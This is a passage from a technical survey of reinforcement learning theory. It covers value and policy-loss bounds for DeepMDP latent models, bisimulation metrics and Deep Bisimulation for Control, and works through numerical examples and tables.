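The first part is the difference between the true and latent values of the same next state. The policy chooses actions with the same probabilities in both processes, because it depends only on $\phi(s')$, so this part is at most $e$. The second part is the difference between the expected values of one function under two distributions, which is at most $K_V L_P$ by the dual form of the Wasserstein distance. Therefore $e \le L_R + \gamma e + \gamma K_V L_P$, and solving for $e$ gives the bound. The same argument works for the optimal values $Q^*$ and $\bar Q^*$.

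In the previous section's example, states $x$ and $y$ have rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and both lead to $y$. An encoder that maps both to one latent point with a reward of 0.55 has $L_R = 0.05$ and $L_P = 0$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound is 0.5, which equals both the actual error at $y$ and the bound from the 2004 theorem. Merging the states of the two-state process with actions $a$ and $b$ gives $L_R = 0.25$ and a bound of 2.5, while the 2004 theorem gives 20, twice the largest possible value. The actual error is 0.41. The 2004 bound is larger here because the metric already adds up differences over the whole future before the theorem multiplies them by $1/(1-\gamma)$, whereas the new bound counts each one-step error only once.

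### What changes when the encoder is learned

The proof assumes nothing about $\phi$, which can be a partition, a trained network or a random function, and need not be continuous. If the encoder merges states that behave differently, the losses are large and the bound is weak, but the theorem still holds. When the encoder is learned, $L_R$, $L_P$ and the Lipschitz constants are properties of trained networks with unknown values, and can no longer be computed from a known process.

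$L_R$ and $L_P$ are especially hard to estimate because they are worst-case errors. A model can have a small average error on its training data and a large error in a state the agent has never visited. Gelada and colleagues consider these global losses infeasible even to measure in large tasks, and *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) calls similar global constraints intractable for high-dimensional inputs. Both papers also prove bounds with local losses, which average over the states a policy visits.

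Part of $L_P$ comes from the encoder and part from the transition model. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in a related bound for agents that face many tasks. The abstraction error measures how much the next latent point depends on details of $s$ that $\phi(s)$ has lost. The model error measures how far the learned transition function is from the best description available in the latent space. A third term covers mistakes about which task the agent is in. Better training of $\bar P$ reduces only the model error, because if the encoder has merged two states that lead to different next latent points, no transition function on the latent space can be right for both.

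The form of the model can also set a lower bound on $L_P$. In their experiments, Gelada and colleagues assume that the environment and the model are both deterministic. The Wasserstein distance is then the distance between the predicted latent point and the encoded outcome, which avoids a computationally demanding calculation with biased gradient estimates. But if the environment is random and the outcome is equally likely to be either of two latent points at distance 1 from each other, any single predicted point is on average at least 0.5 away from the outcome, so $L_P$ is at least 0.5 however long training lasts.

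### Merged states, bisimulation and policy loss

Gelada and colleagues also show what the latent distance between two states implies about their values. The true value of $s_1$ is close to its latent value, the latent values of $\phi(s_1)$ and $\phi(s_2)$ differ by at most $K_V$ times their distance, and the latent value of $s_2$ is close to its true value. Adding the three gaps gives their Theorem 1:

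$$\big|Q^{\bar\pi}(s_1,a) - Q^{\bar\pi}(s_2,a)\big| \le K_V\, \bar d\big(\phi(s_1),\phi(s_2)\big) + \frac{2\,(L_R + \gamma K_V L_P)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\bar d$ is the distance in the latent space. If both losses are zero, the encoder never merges two states whose values differ under such a policy.

Theorem 3 replaces the difference in value with the bisimulation metric $d$, with weights $c_R = 1-\gamma$ and $c_T = \gamma$. The proof treats the true process and the latent process as two parts of one larger MDP, so that $d$ can compare a state $s$ with its own encoding. That distance is at most $L_R + \gamma K_V L_P$, where $K_V$ now stands for the constant of the optimal latent policy. The triangle inequality then gives

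$$d(s_1,s_2) \le (1-\gamma)K_V\, \bar d\big(\phi(s_1),\phi(s_2)\big) + 2\,(L_R + \gamma K_V L_P).$$

If the losses are small, states that are close in the latent space are close to bisimilar. But small losses do not ensure that bisimilar states are close in the latent space. For example, an encoder that copies the entire camera image, together with a model that predicts every pixel, has zero loss, yet the encoder keeps apart two observations that differ only in a background video.

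For policy loss, let $\bar\pi^*$ be the best policy in the latent model. Its latent value is within the value-error bound of $V^*$, and its true value is within the same bound of its latent value. Theorem 5 adds the two:

$$V^*(s) - V^{\bar\pi^*}(s) \le \frac{2\,(L_R + \gamma K_V L_P)}{1-\gamma}.$$

This bound on policy loss is only twice the bound on value error. The classical argument multiplies the bound by a further $1/(1-\gamma)$ because it uses only the accuracy of the agent's value estimates. Here the value-error bound applies directly to the policy that the agent runs.

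The counterexample to Taylor and colleagues' result on arbitrary policies does not violate this bound. The merged states $x$ and $y$ lead to $u$ and $w$ respectively, and the policy earns 1 in $u$ and nothing in $w$. The model predicts $u$ and $w$ with equal probability, so half of the predicted probability is on the wrong state. If any two distinct points in the latent space are at distance 1, then $L_P = 0.5$, and $K_V = 1$ because the latent values span a range of 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound is 4.5, and the actual error in $x$ is 0.45. Although $u$ and $w$ are bisimilar, the policy can treat them differently, and the latent distance between them makes confusing them count as a prediction error.

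### The Lipschitz constant of the latent values

Suppose the latent reward changes by at most $K_R$ per unit of latent distance, and one step of the latent model stretches the distance between two points by at most a factor $K_P$, measured by the Wasserstein distance between their next-state distributions. Gelada and colleagues find $K_V$ for the optimal latent policy by following value iteration. If the current value estimate has constant $K_n$, the next one has a constant of at most $K_R + \gamma K_P K_n$. Starting from zero, this adds up to a geometric series:

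$$K_V \le K_R\big(1 + \gamma K_P + (\gamma K_P)^2 + \dots\big) = \frac{K_R}{1-\gamma K_P}.$$

The sum is finite only if $K_P < 1/\gamma$. A small difference between two latent points may grow from step to step, but discounting has to shrink it faster. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $K_R = K_P = 1$, the constant $K_V$ is 100. The bound on value error is then

$$100\,L_R + 9{,}900\,L_P,$$

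and the largest possible value is 100.

| $K_P$ at $\gamma = 0.99$, $K_R = 1$ | $K_V$ | Factor on $L_P$ | With $L_R = 0$, value-error bound is vacuous from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 196 | $L_P = 0.51$ |
| 0.9 | 9.17 | 908 | $L_P = 0.11$ |
| 1 | 100 | 9,900 | $L_P = 0.0101$ |
| 1.01 | 10,000 | 990,000 | $L_P = 0.0001$ |
| 1.02 | no bound | no bound | always |

Gelada and colleagues call the assumption $K_P < 1/\gamma$ "relatively strong". They note that a process can behave well without it, and that the assumption is unnecessary when every episode ends within a fixed time, because the series then has finitely many terms. But the sum can still be very large. At $K_P = 1.02$, it is 169 for episodes of 100 steps and about 1.75 million for 1,000 steps.

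Even simple motion can violate the assumption. A state for the ball in Pong might consist of its position and its velocity per step. Two balls at the same position with different velocities move apart, and one step can increase the Euclidean distance between two such states by a factor of 1.62. This factor depends on the geometry of the latent space as well as on the game. If the latent space stretches the velocity coordinate a hundredfold, $K_P$ falls to 1.005 and $K_V$ to just under 200, but each error in predicted velocity then counts a hundred times as much in $L_P$.

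The formula covers the optimal latent policy and policies that ignore the state, but an agent in the middle of training usually follows neither. For other policies, $K_P$ has to describe the transitions under the policy's own mixture of actions, and a policy that switches abruptly from one action to another can make neighbouring points diverge. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this effect for deterministic processes. If the policy's action changes by at most $L_\pi$ per unit of distance and the dynamics have Lipschitz constant $L_f$, the paper's bound requires $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi) < 1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L_f = 1$, $L_\pi$ must be below 0.0101, so the policy's action can hardly vary. The paper leaves open what happens when the product is 1 or more. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*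 (2026) assumes a single Lipschitz constant for all the policies it considers and calls this assumption standard.

Training can reduce the constants. Gelada and colleagues add a gradient penalty to discourage steep networks, but a penalty at sampled points does not limit the slope everywhere. Timor and colleagues warn that a smoother model may predict less accurately, in which case the bound improves only if $K_V$ falls by a larger factor than $L_P$ rises.

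### Shrinking the latent space

$L_P$ is a distance in the latent space, so an encoder can make it arbitrarily small by drawing all the latent points closer together, but this does not improve the bound. If we multiply every latent point by 0.01 and rewrite the reward and transition functions to match, $L_P$ falls to a hundredth of its old value. The same changes in reward now occur over a hundredth of the distance, so $K_R$ rises a hundredfold. Since $K_P$ stays the same, $K_V$ also rises a hundredfold, and the product $K_V L_P$ is unchanged.

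In the extreme case, the encoder maps every state to a single point. $L_P$ is then zero, but the model can predict only one reward for each action. If an action's true rewards range from 0 to 1, $L_R$ is at least 0.5, and the value-error bound at $\gamma = 0.99$ is at least 50. All values lie between 0 and 100, so guessing 50 for every state gives the same guarantee. The policy-loss bound is at least 100, which is vacuous because no policy can lose more than that.

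The training objective adds the two losses without multiplying $L_P$ by $K_V$, so shrinking the latent space lowers the objective without necessarily lowering the bound. Gelada and colleagues observed this kind of representation collapse on Atari games, where an encoder trained only on the reward and transition losses mapped every state to zero.

### Total variation and KL divergence

The Wasserstein distance enters the proof only once, to limit how much the expected latent value differs between the true and predicted next points. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, give an exact formula for what the proof is limiting. For a policy that runs for $H$ steps without discounting, the true return minus the model's return is

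$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}\Big[R - \hat R + \mathbb{E}_{P}\hat V_{t+1} - \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\hat V_{t+1}\Big],$$

where hats mark the model and the outer expectation runs over the states and actions that the policy visits in the true process. Only errors that change the predicted value contribute to the difference. Any measure of distance between distributions that limits the last two terms will give a value bound.

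Total variation does this with fewer assumptions. It is the Wasserstein distance for a space in which any two distinct points are at distance 1, so the range of the latent values takes the place of $K_V$. With rewards between 0 and 1, that range is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, whatever the dynamics and the policy. If $L_{TV}$ is the worst total variation error, the value error is at most

$$\frac{L_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma L_{TV}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

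At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is $100\,L_R + 9{,}900\,L_{TV}$, the same factors as before, and it still holds when $K_P$ is 1.02.

As with continuous states, the drawback of total variation is that it ignores how close a wrong prediction is to the truth. Zhu and colleagues prove that a model can have a total variation error of 1 and still give exact values for every policy. This can happen when the model predicts the game correctly but gets the background video wrong. They also prove that an arbitrarily small transition error can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied actions, though the policy-loss bound still limits the resulting loss in value.

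Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how improbable a model makes the true outcomes, matters because many world models train by maximising the probability of the observed next state. Pinsker's inequality says that total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so a small KL divergence also bounds the value error. Because of the square root, the KL divergence must be very small for the bound to be informative. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and with no reward error, it must stay below about 0.0002 in every state. This cannot be checked from the training loss, because the loss also includes the environment's own randomness, which the agent does not know.

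The value and policy-loss bounds still hold after these substitutions, but the representation bound and the link to the bisimulation metric do not. With total variation, the latent values are bounded but need not be smooth, so two latent points that are very close can have very different values. Small losses still guarantee similar values for two states with exactly the same encoding, but not for states whose encodings are only close.

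Gelada and colleagues also consider the energy distance, which compares the typical distance between samples from the two distributions with the typical distances between samples within each. The corresponding measure of smoothness depends on how much the value changes over the whole space rather than on its steepest slope. This suits Pong, where the value is almost constant except for one abrupt change, because a tiny shift of the paddle can decide whether it reaches the ball.

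Another option is to train the model directly on errors in expected value. Asadi and colleagues showed in 2018 that this loss equals the Wasserstein distance if it takes the worst case over all value functions with Lipschitz constant 1. Some later latent models extend the Wasserstein distance to whole trajectories. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a family of these models that minimises the transport cost between real and latent trajectories, with the local reward and transition losses as added penalties.

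### How tight the bounds are

The total variation bound is a form of the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 for a true process and a model that share the same states. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the best possible version. The usual proof charges for newly misplaced probability at every step, and over a long horizon the total can exceed all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr track the overlap between the true and predicted distributions instead. If the model misplaces at most a share $p$ of the probability at each step, the overlap after $t$ steps is at least $(1-p)^t$. With a reward error of at most $\epsilon_R$, the value error is at most

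$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

A two-state process attains this bound exactly. Each state leads only to itself, with a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The model gives the first state a reward of $1-\epsilon_R$ and a probability $p$ of moving to the second at each step.

| Misplaced probability per step, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon_R = 0$ | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
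|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.05 | 495 | 83.2 |

The new bound never exceeds the largest possible value, but a model that misplaces 5 percent of the probability at each step can still be wrong by 83 percent of the value range. For small errors the two bounds are almost equal, and Lobel and Parr show that no bound linear in the errors can improve on the old one in that case.

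Their result does not cover the Wasserstein version, but a simple process shows that this version can be nearly exact too. Let the state be a number between 0 and 1 that is also the reward. In the true process the number rises by 0.01 per step until it reaches 1, while the model predicts that it never changes. The encoder leaves the state unchanged, so $L_R = 0$, $L_P = 0.01$ and $K_R = K_P = 1$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is 99. The actual error at state 0 is 62.8, since the model predicts a value of 0 there and the true value is 62.8. If the number rises by only 0.001 per step, the bound and this error both round to 9.9.

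Actual errors are usually much smaller than the worst-case bound. Timor and colleagues compared the two in 525 deterministic test problems whose Lipschitz constants they could calculate from a formula. The bound held in every problem, but it was a median of 29 times the actual error on 375 linear control problems with quadratic rewards and 286 times on 150 synthetic problems. In the most extreme cases, it was within 0.1 percent of the actual error.

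Much of the slack seems to come from the global Lipschitz constants. In a second experiment, Timor and colleagues used the bound to predict the best ratio of transition samples to reward samples for a fixed budget. With global constants, the predicted ratio was about 2,000 times too large at the median, even though $\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi)$ was only about 0.23. On other test problems, they replaced the constants with the measured sensitivity of the value to each model error, and the typical discrepancy was about 6 percent. Measuring that sensitivity requires evaluating the policy under slightly altered versions of the true process, which they say may be impractical at scale.

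## Training latent distances to equal bisimulation distances

When a DeepMDP's losses are small, states that are close in its latent space are close to bisimilar. But states that are close to bisimilar can still be far apart in the latent space, as may happen with two frames that differ only in a background video. The other way of extending the 2004 theorem is to train the encoder to make the distance between two latent points equal the bisimulation distance between their states, with the aim that states are close in the latent space if and only if they are close to bisimilar. Most later work builds on Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*.

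Exact distances would also solve the problem of the Lipschitz constant $K_V$. With $c_R = 1$, two states' values differ by at most their bisimulation distance, so $K_V$ would be 1 whatever the dynamics. However, the bound would need a new error term for the gap between the learned distances and the true ones.

### The on-policy metric

The 2004 metric takes a maximum over all actions. A robot's motor commands form a continuum, so an agent cannot try them all. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, tied the metric to a single policy instead. Write $r^\pi_s$ for the expected reward in state $s$ when $\pi$ chooses the action, and $P^\pi_s$ for the resulting distribution over next states. The on-policy bisimulation metric is the solution of

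$$d_\pi(s,t) = |r^\pi_s - r^\pi_t| + \gamma\, W_{d_\pi}\big(P^\pi_s, P^\pi_t\big).$$

The weights are $c_R = 1$ and $c_T = \gamma$, so distances are in the same units as values. The contraction argument for the 2004 metric also shows that this solution is unique. Castro proved that

$$|V^\pi(s) - V^\pi(t)| \le d_\pi(s,t).$$

The proof follows the one for $V^*$ but skips the step that compares two maxima, because the policy has already fixed the actions.

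In the two-state process from the background section, the optimal policy earns 0.5 in state 0 and 1 in state 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the equation becomes $d_\pi = 0.5 + 0.72\,d_\pi$, so $d_\pi = 1.79$. The all-actions metric bounded the value gap by 4, and the true gap is 0.29. The on-policy bound is tighter because it excludes action $a$, which the policy never takes in state 1.

The distance $d_\pi$ can also be larger than the all-actions distance. Luo and colleagues point out that $d_\pi$ between two bisimilar states can be nonzero even under an optimal policy, if the policy breaks a tie between actions differently in each state. Suppose two observations differ only in the background. In both, action $a$ gives a reward of 0.9 now and nothing afterwards, while $b$ gives nothing now and a reward of 1 at the next step. At $\gamma = 0.9$ both actions have value 0.9. A policy that takes $a$ in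 one observation and $b$ in the other is optimal, but $d_\pi$ between the observations is $0.9 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.8$, while the all-actions distance is zero.

Luo and colleagues also prove that $d_\pi$ is zero for such a pair if the policy ignores the background. But an agent's policy acts on the encoder's output, so it reliably ignores the background only once the encoder has removed it.

### DBC's loss, term by term

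Castro learned a distance for deterministic processes, in which the Wasserstein distance is simply the distance between the two next states. DBC learns an encoder, allows random transitions, and improves the policy at the same time. The agent acts, stores each transition in a replay buffer, draws a batch of stored transitions, and pairs each with another from the same batch. It then updates the policy, the encoder and a latent dynamics model $\hat P$ in turn. For each pair $i, j$ the encoder's loss is

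$$J(\phi) = \Big(\|z_i - z_j\|_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot \mid \bar z_i, a_i),\, \hat P(\cdot \mid \bar z_j, a_j)\big)\Big)^2.$$

The first term is the latent distance, the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. Its target is the sum of the other two terms, the difference in reward and the discounted distance between the predicted next latent points. The bars on $\bar z$ mean that these points are held constant when computing the gradient. If the rewards are 0.6 and 0.5 and the predictions are 0.3 apart, the target at $\gamma = 0.99$ is $0.1 + 0.297 = 0.397$, and the update moves $z_i$ and $z_j$ so that the distance between them is closer to 0.397. Each update is roughly one application of the operator that defines the metric, limited to the sampled pairs.

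DBC uses $\hat P$ only to train the encoder, although Zhang and colleagues suggest it could also be used for planning. The agent chooses its actions with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that trains a policy alongside a critic, a network that estimates action values. The critic's error also trains the encoder.

The loss departs from the theory in several places, most basically by following one policy instead of comparing all actions. It doesn't follow even that policy exactly. The metric $d_\pi$ uses expected rewards under the current policy, but the stored rewards are single samples and, as Luo and colleagues note, come from earlier policies. Suppose each of two states always leads back to itself, and in both the policy chooses with equal probability between an action that pays 1 and an action that pays 0. The expected rewards are equal, so $d_\pi = 0$, but two sampled rewards differ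 by 0.5 on average. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the updates settle at a distance of $0.5/(1-\gamma) = 50$, half the largest possible distance. Luo and colleagues describe a later method, RAP, that corrects for this by subtracting an estimate of the rewards' variance.

DBC also replaces the Wasserstein distance used so far, the 1-Wasserstein distance, with the 2-Wasserstein distance, which squares each distance before averaging and takes the square root at the end. For two Gaussian distributions with means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ it has a simple formula:

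$$W_2^2 = \|\mu_i - \mu_j\|_2^2 + \big\|\Sigma_i^{1/2} - \Sigma_j^{1/2}\big\|_F^2,$$

where the last term sums the squared entries of the matrix. This avoids solving a transport problem for every pair, but it requires a Gaussian model. If the environment jumps to one of two separate points, a Gaussian puts much of its probability between them, where no outcome ever lands.

*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) had to assume without proof that a bisimulation metric with $W_2$ exists for random transitions. *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (Kemertas and Jepson, 2022) then proved that it exists, is unique and satisfies the value bounds. The bounds still hold because $W_2$ is never smaller than $W_1$, but the distances can be much larger than necessary. In the four-state process where $s$ and $t$ reach the rewarding state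 with probabilities 0.50 and 0.52, with $c_R = 1$ and $\gamma = c_T = 0.9$, $W_1$ gives $d(s,t) = 0.18$, which equals the value gap. $W_2$ gives 1.27, seven times as large, so a given cluster radius merges fewer states.

The mismatch between norms can do more damage. DBC measures the latent distance with the $L_1$ norm, the sum of absolute differences, but $W_2$ uses the ordinary Euclidean distance. In 50 dimensions, the size of DBC's latent space, the $L_1$ distance can be up to $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$ times the Euclidean one. Consider two states that lead only to themselves, with rewards of 1 and 0. At $\gamma = 0.99$ their values are 100 and 0, and $d_\pi = 100$. If the two latent points differ along a single axis, the norms agree and the loss is zero at distance 100. If the difference is spread evenly over all 50 axes, a distance $x$ has zero loss when

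$$x = 1 + 0.99\,\frac{x}{7.07},$$

which gives $x = 1.16$. Both encoders have zero loss with a perfect dynamics model, yet in one of them a latent distance of 1.16 separates values that differ by 100.

Luo and colleagues found another change in DBC's released code, which replaces absolute differences with the Huber distance. This squares and halves any difference below 1, so a reward difference of 0.1 becomes 0.005. The Huber distance is not a metric because it violates the triangle inequality. On a line, the distance between the points 0 and 1 is 0.5, but their distances to the midpoint add up to only $0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25$.

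The last departure is that the target uses the learned dynamics model $\hat P$ where the definition has the true transition distribution, so even a perfectly trained encoder can recover only the learned model's metric. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong note that $W_2$, the mismatched norms and the learned model each violate the conditions under which earlier work proved that a unique metric exists. They show that a unique, bounded metric exists for a learned model with $W_1$ if the model's predictions stay within a compact state space. Without this restriction, training can make the latent distances grow without bound.

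### DBC's value bound

Zhang and colleagues write $\tilde d$ for the distance that DBC should learn. In Theorem 1, they conclude that if the policy improves continuously until it is optimal, the distances converge to the on-policy metric of the optimal policy, $d_{\pi^*}$. They acknowledge in the proof that distances can shrink as well as grow while the policy changes. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong consider the assumption of continuous improvement too strong, because the policy learns from an encoder that is itself still in training.

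Theorem 2 covers an MDP formed by merging states within a radius $\varepsilon$, with weights $c_R = 1-c$ and $c_T = c$. Its bound on the value error is $2\varepsilon/((1-\gamma)(1-c))$, the same as the 2004 bound for clusters. To account for imperfect training, Zhang and colleagues define the metric-learning error

$$\mathcal{L} = \sup_{s,t}\Big|\,\|\phi(s)-\phi(t)\|_1 - \tilde d(s,t)\Big|$$

and extend the bound to

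$$\big|V^*(s) - \bar V^*(\phi(s))\big| \le \frac{2\varepsilon + 2\mathcal{L}}{(1-\gamma)(1-c)}.$$

The factor of 2 on $\mathcal{L}$ is unnecessary. Two members of a cluster are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart in the latent space, so their true distance is at most $2\varepsilon + \mathcal{L}$. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong derive the bound in this form.

At $\gamma = c = 0.99$ the printed bound is $20{,}000\,(\varepsilon + \mathcal{L})$. No value exceeds 100, so the bound is vacuous once $\varepsilon + \mathcal{L}$ reaches 0.005, which is half a percent of the range of distances. DBC's loss uses the weights 1 and $\gamma$, which makes every distance 100 times larger, but the threshold is still half a percent of the range. DBC forms no clusters, because its policy and critic take $\phi(s)$ directly, so $\varepsilon$ can be set to 0 and the bound then depends only on $\mathcal{L}$.

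Nobody can measure $\mathcal{L}$ for a task with camera images, because it is a worst case over all pairs of states, including ones the agent has never seen, and it compares the latent distance with a metric that is infeasible to compute at that scale. The exact algorithm of Ferns and colleagues failed even on a grid with 100 states.

A low training loss does not show that the metric-learning error is small. The loss compares each latent distance with a target computed from the encoder's own latent distances, so it measures only whether those distances are consistent with each other. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, the loss is zero for an encoder whose metric-learning error is almost 99. Small disagreements can also add up, even with matching norms and a perfect dynamics model. If every latent distance is within $\rho$ of its target, the contraction argument guarantees only $\mathcal{L}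 \le \rho/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, with the weights of DBC's loss, every latent distance would have to be less than 0.005 from its target for the printed bound to be informative.

### Evaluating a policy and choosing actions

A more basic problem with Theorem 2 is that its proof, in the paper's appendix, applies the 2004 theorem on merged states to $\tilde d$, which Theorem 1 defines as the metric of the optimal policy. The 2004 theorem holds for the all-actions metric, and a small example shows that the two metrics are not interchangeable.

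Let $x$ and $y$ be states that lead only to themselves. In $x$, action $a$ pays 1 and $b$ pays 0. In $y$, action $b$ pays 1 and $a$ pays 0. The optimal policy takes $a$ in $x$ and $b$ in $y$ and earns 1 per step in both, so

$$d_{\pi^*}(x,y) = |1 - 1| + \gamma\, d_{\pi^*}(x,y) = 0.$$

An encoder that matched $d_{\pi^*}$ perfectly would map $x$ and $y$ to the same point. With $\varepsilon = \mathcal{L} = 0$, Theorem 2 would then imply that merging them causes no error. But if the merged process weights the two states equally, each action has a reward of 0.5. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the optimal value of the merged process is therefore 5, while the true optimal value is 10 in both states.

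The policy loss is just as large. A policy that sees only the merged state and takes $a$ with probability $p$ earns an expected reward of $p$ per step in $x$ and $1-p$ in $y$, so it loses at least half of the optimal value in one of them. Changing $p$ over time does not help, because the expected rewards in $x$ and $y$ still add up to 1 at every step.

The on-policy metric can be used to evaluate the optimal policy $\pi^*$. If we average the rewards that $\pi^*$ earns in $x$ and $y$, the merged state has a reward of 1 per step and a value of 10, which is correct. But $\pi^*$ has to distinguish $x$ from $y$, and the agent can't do that after the merge.

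Theorem 2 is correct if $\tilde d$ is the all-actions metric, but DBC's loss does not train the encoder towards that metric. Reading $\tilde d$ as $d_{\pi^*}$ fits the loss but makes Theorem 2 false. Theorem 5, which bounds the difference between two states' optimal values, holds for both metrics because $V^*$ is the value of $\pi^*$. Zhang and colleagues also infer that states close in $\tilde d$ are more likely to share optimal actions, but $x$ and $y$ have opposite optimal actions even though their distance under $d_{\pi^*}$ is zero.

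The same ambiguity affects their Theorem 4, which states that the latent space keeps every variable that influences present or future reward. They use this theorem to argue for reusing an encoder on related tasks. In the proof, $\tilde d$ has a maximum over actions. But under $d_{\pi^*}$ the claim fails for $x$ and $y$, because the encoder discards the one variable that determines which action gives reward.

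Together with the tie-breaking example of Luo and colleagues, this shows that the optimal policy's metric can separate observations that an agent should merge for control, and can also merge states that the agent needs to distinguish. In practice, minimizing the critic's error might still separate $x$ and $y$, because their action values differ, but no bound based on the metric accounts for this.

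Kemertas and Jepson show how an agent can use on-policy metrics for control. Their procedure computes $d_\pi$ for the current policy, merges states, evaluates the policy on the merged process, and then improves the policy separately in each original state. It repeats these steps for the new policy. If the policies settle, the policy loss is at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(2\varepsilon + \frac{\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\Big),$$

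where $n$ is the number of iterations used to compute the metric and $\delta$ is the most that the improvement step falls short of the best one-step choice in any state. If the policies keep changing, the limiting bound is larger by another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

For an agent that sees $x$ and $y$ as one state, $\delta$ is at least 0.5, because no single choice is best in both. With an exact metric and $\varepsilon = 0$, the bound at $\gamma = 0.9$ is 5, which equals the loss from choosing at random. Even with a perfect improvement step, the bound at $\gamma = 0.99$ is vacuous once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.0025, on a scale of distances from 0 to 100.

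### Splitting the metric-learning error

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong avoid the problem with Theorem 2 by bounding the value of the current policy instead of the optimal value. Their merged process averages the rewards and transitions of $\pi$ over each cluster. If any two members of a cluster are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart in $d_\pi$ and $c_T \ge \gamma$, their own Theorem 2 gives

$$\big|V^\pi(s) - \bar V^\pi(\Phi(s))\big| \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{c_R(1-\gamma)},$$

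where $\Phi(s)$ is the cluster that contains $s$. For $x$ and $y$ under the optimal policy, both sides are zero.

Their Theorem 4 also accounts for learning errors. It involves three distances: the true metric $d_\pi$, the metric $\hat d_\pi$ that the same equation would give with the learned rewards and dynamics, and the latent distance that the encoder produces. The encoder error $\mathcal{E}_\phi$ is the largest gap between the latent distance and $\hat d_\pi$. The reward error $\mathcal{E}_r$ is the largest error in the policy's expected reward. The transition error $\mathcal{E}_P$ is the largest Wasserstein distance, measured with $d_\pi$, between the true and predicted next-state distributions.

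Let $D$ be the largest gap between $d_\pi$ and $\hat d_\pi$. Each distance compares two states, so reward errors change it by at most $2c_R\mathcal{E}_r$ and transition errors by at most $2c_T\mathcal{E}_P$. The two metrics also disagree about the distances between next states, which adds at most $c_T D$. So

$$D \le 2c_R\,\mathcal{E}_r + 2c_T\,\mathcal{E}_P + c_T D, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad D \le \frac{2c_R\,\mathcal{E}_r + 2c_T\,\mathcal{E}_P}{1-c_T}.$$

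The latent distance is therefore within $\mathcal{E}_\phi + D$ of $d_\pi$. Let $\hat\varepsilon$ be the cluster radius in the latent space. Two states in the same cluster have a true distance of at most $2\hat\varepsilon + \mathcal{E}_\phi + D$, and the usual argument for merged states then gives

$$\big|V^\pi(s) - \bar V^\pi(\Phi(s))\big| \le \frac{2\hat\varepsilon + \mathcal{E}_\phi}{c_R(1-\gamma)} + \frac{2\,(c_R\mathcal{E}_r + c_T\mathcal{E}_P)}{c_R(1-\gamma)(1-c_T)}.$$

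With $c_R = 1$ and $c_T = \gamma$, the largest possible bisimulation distance is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Error | Coefficient, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Coefficient, $\gamma = 0.99$ | At $\gamma = 0.99$, vacuous from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster radius $\hat\varepsilon$ | 20 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Encoder error $\mathcal{E}_\phi$ | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| Reward error $\mathcal{E}_r$ | 200 | 20,000 | 0.005 |
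| Transition error $\mathcal{E}_P$ | 180 | 19,800 | 0.0051 |

Each limit in the last column assumes that the other errors are zero. At $\gamma = 0.99$, distances run from 0 to 100, so the encoder may be wrong by up to 1 percent of the range. The dynamics model must be far more accurate. Moving one ten-thousandth of the probability across the full distance of 100 gives $\mathcal{E}_P = 0.01$ and a bound of 198. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong note that DBC can avoid most of the reward error by training on observed rewards, but only if the rewards and the policy are deterministic.

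The coefficient on the reward error here is 200 times larger than in the bound of Gelada and colleagues, where it is 100 at the same discount factor. As in the 2004 bound, errors accumulate twice, once in the metric and once in the merged process. Comparing two states contributes the remaining factor of 2.

Theorem 4 also leaves out the learned model's prediction errors. Its merged process uses exact averages of the true rewards and transitions, so the learned model affects only which states are merged. For an agent that calculates values from its learned model, the prediction errors have to be added to the bound separately.

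The proof of Theorem 4 uses $W_1$, while DBC uses $W_2$. The more general lemma by Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong covers $W_2$ only for $c_T$ below about 0.71, and it leaves a positive error even when the model is perfect. Kemertas and Jepson later proved that changing the distance between every pair of states by at most $x$ changes $W_2$ by at most $x$, just as for $W_1$. With that result, the derivation of Theorem 4 also works for $W_2$, without the restriction on $c_T$ or the extra error, provided that $\mathcal{E}_P$ is also measured in $W_2$.

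### Choosing a shorter horizon for the metric

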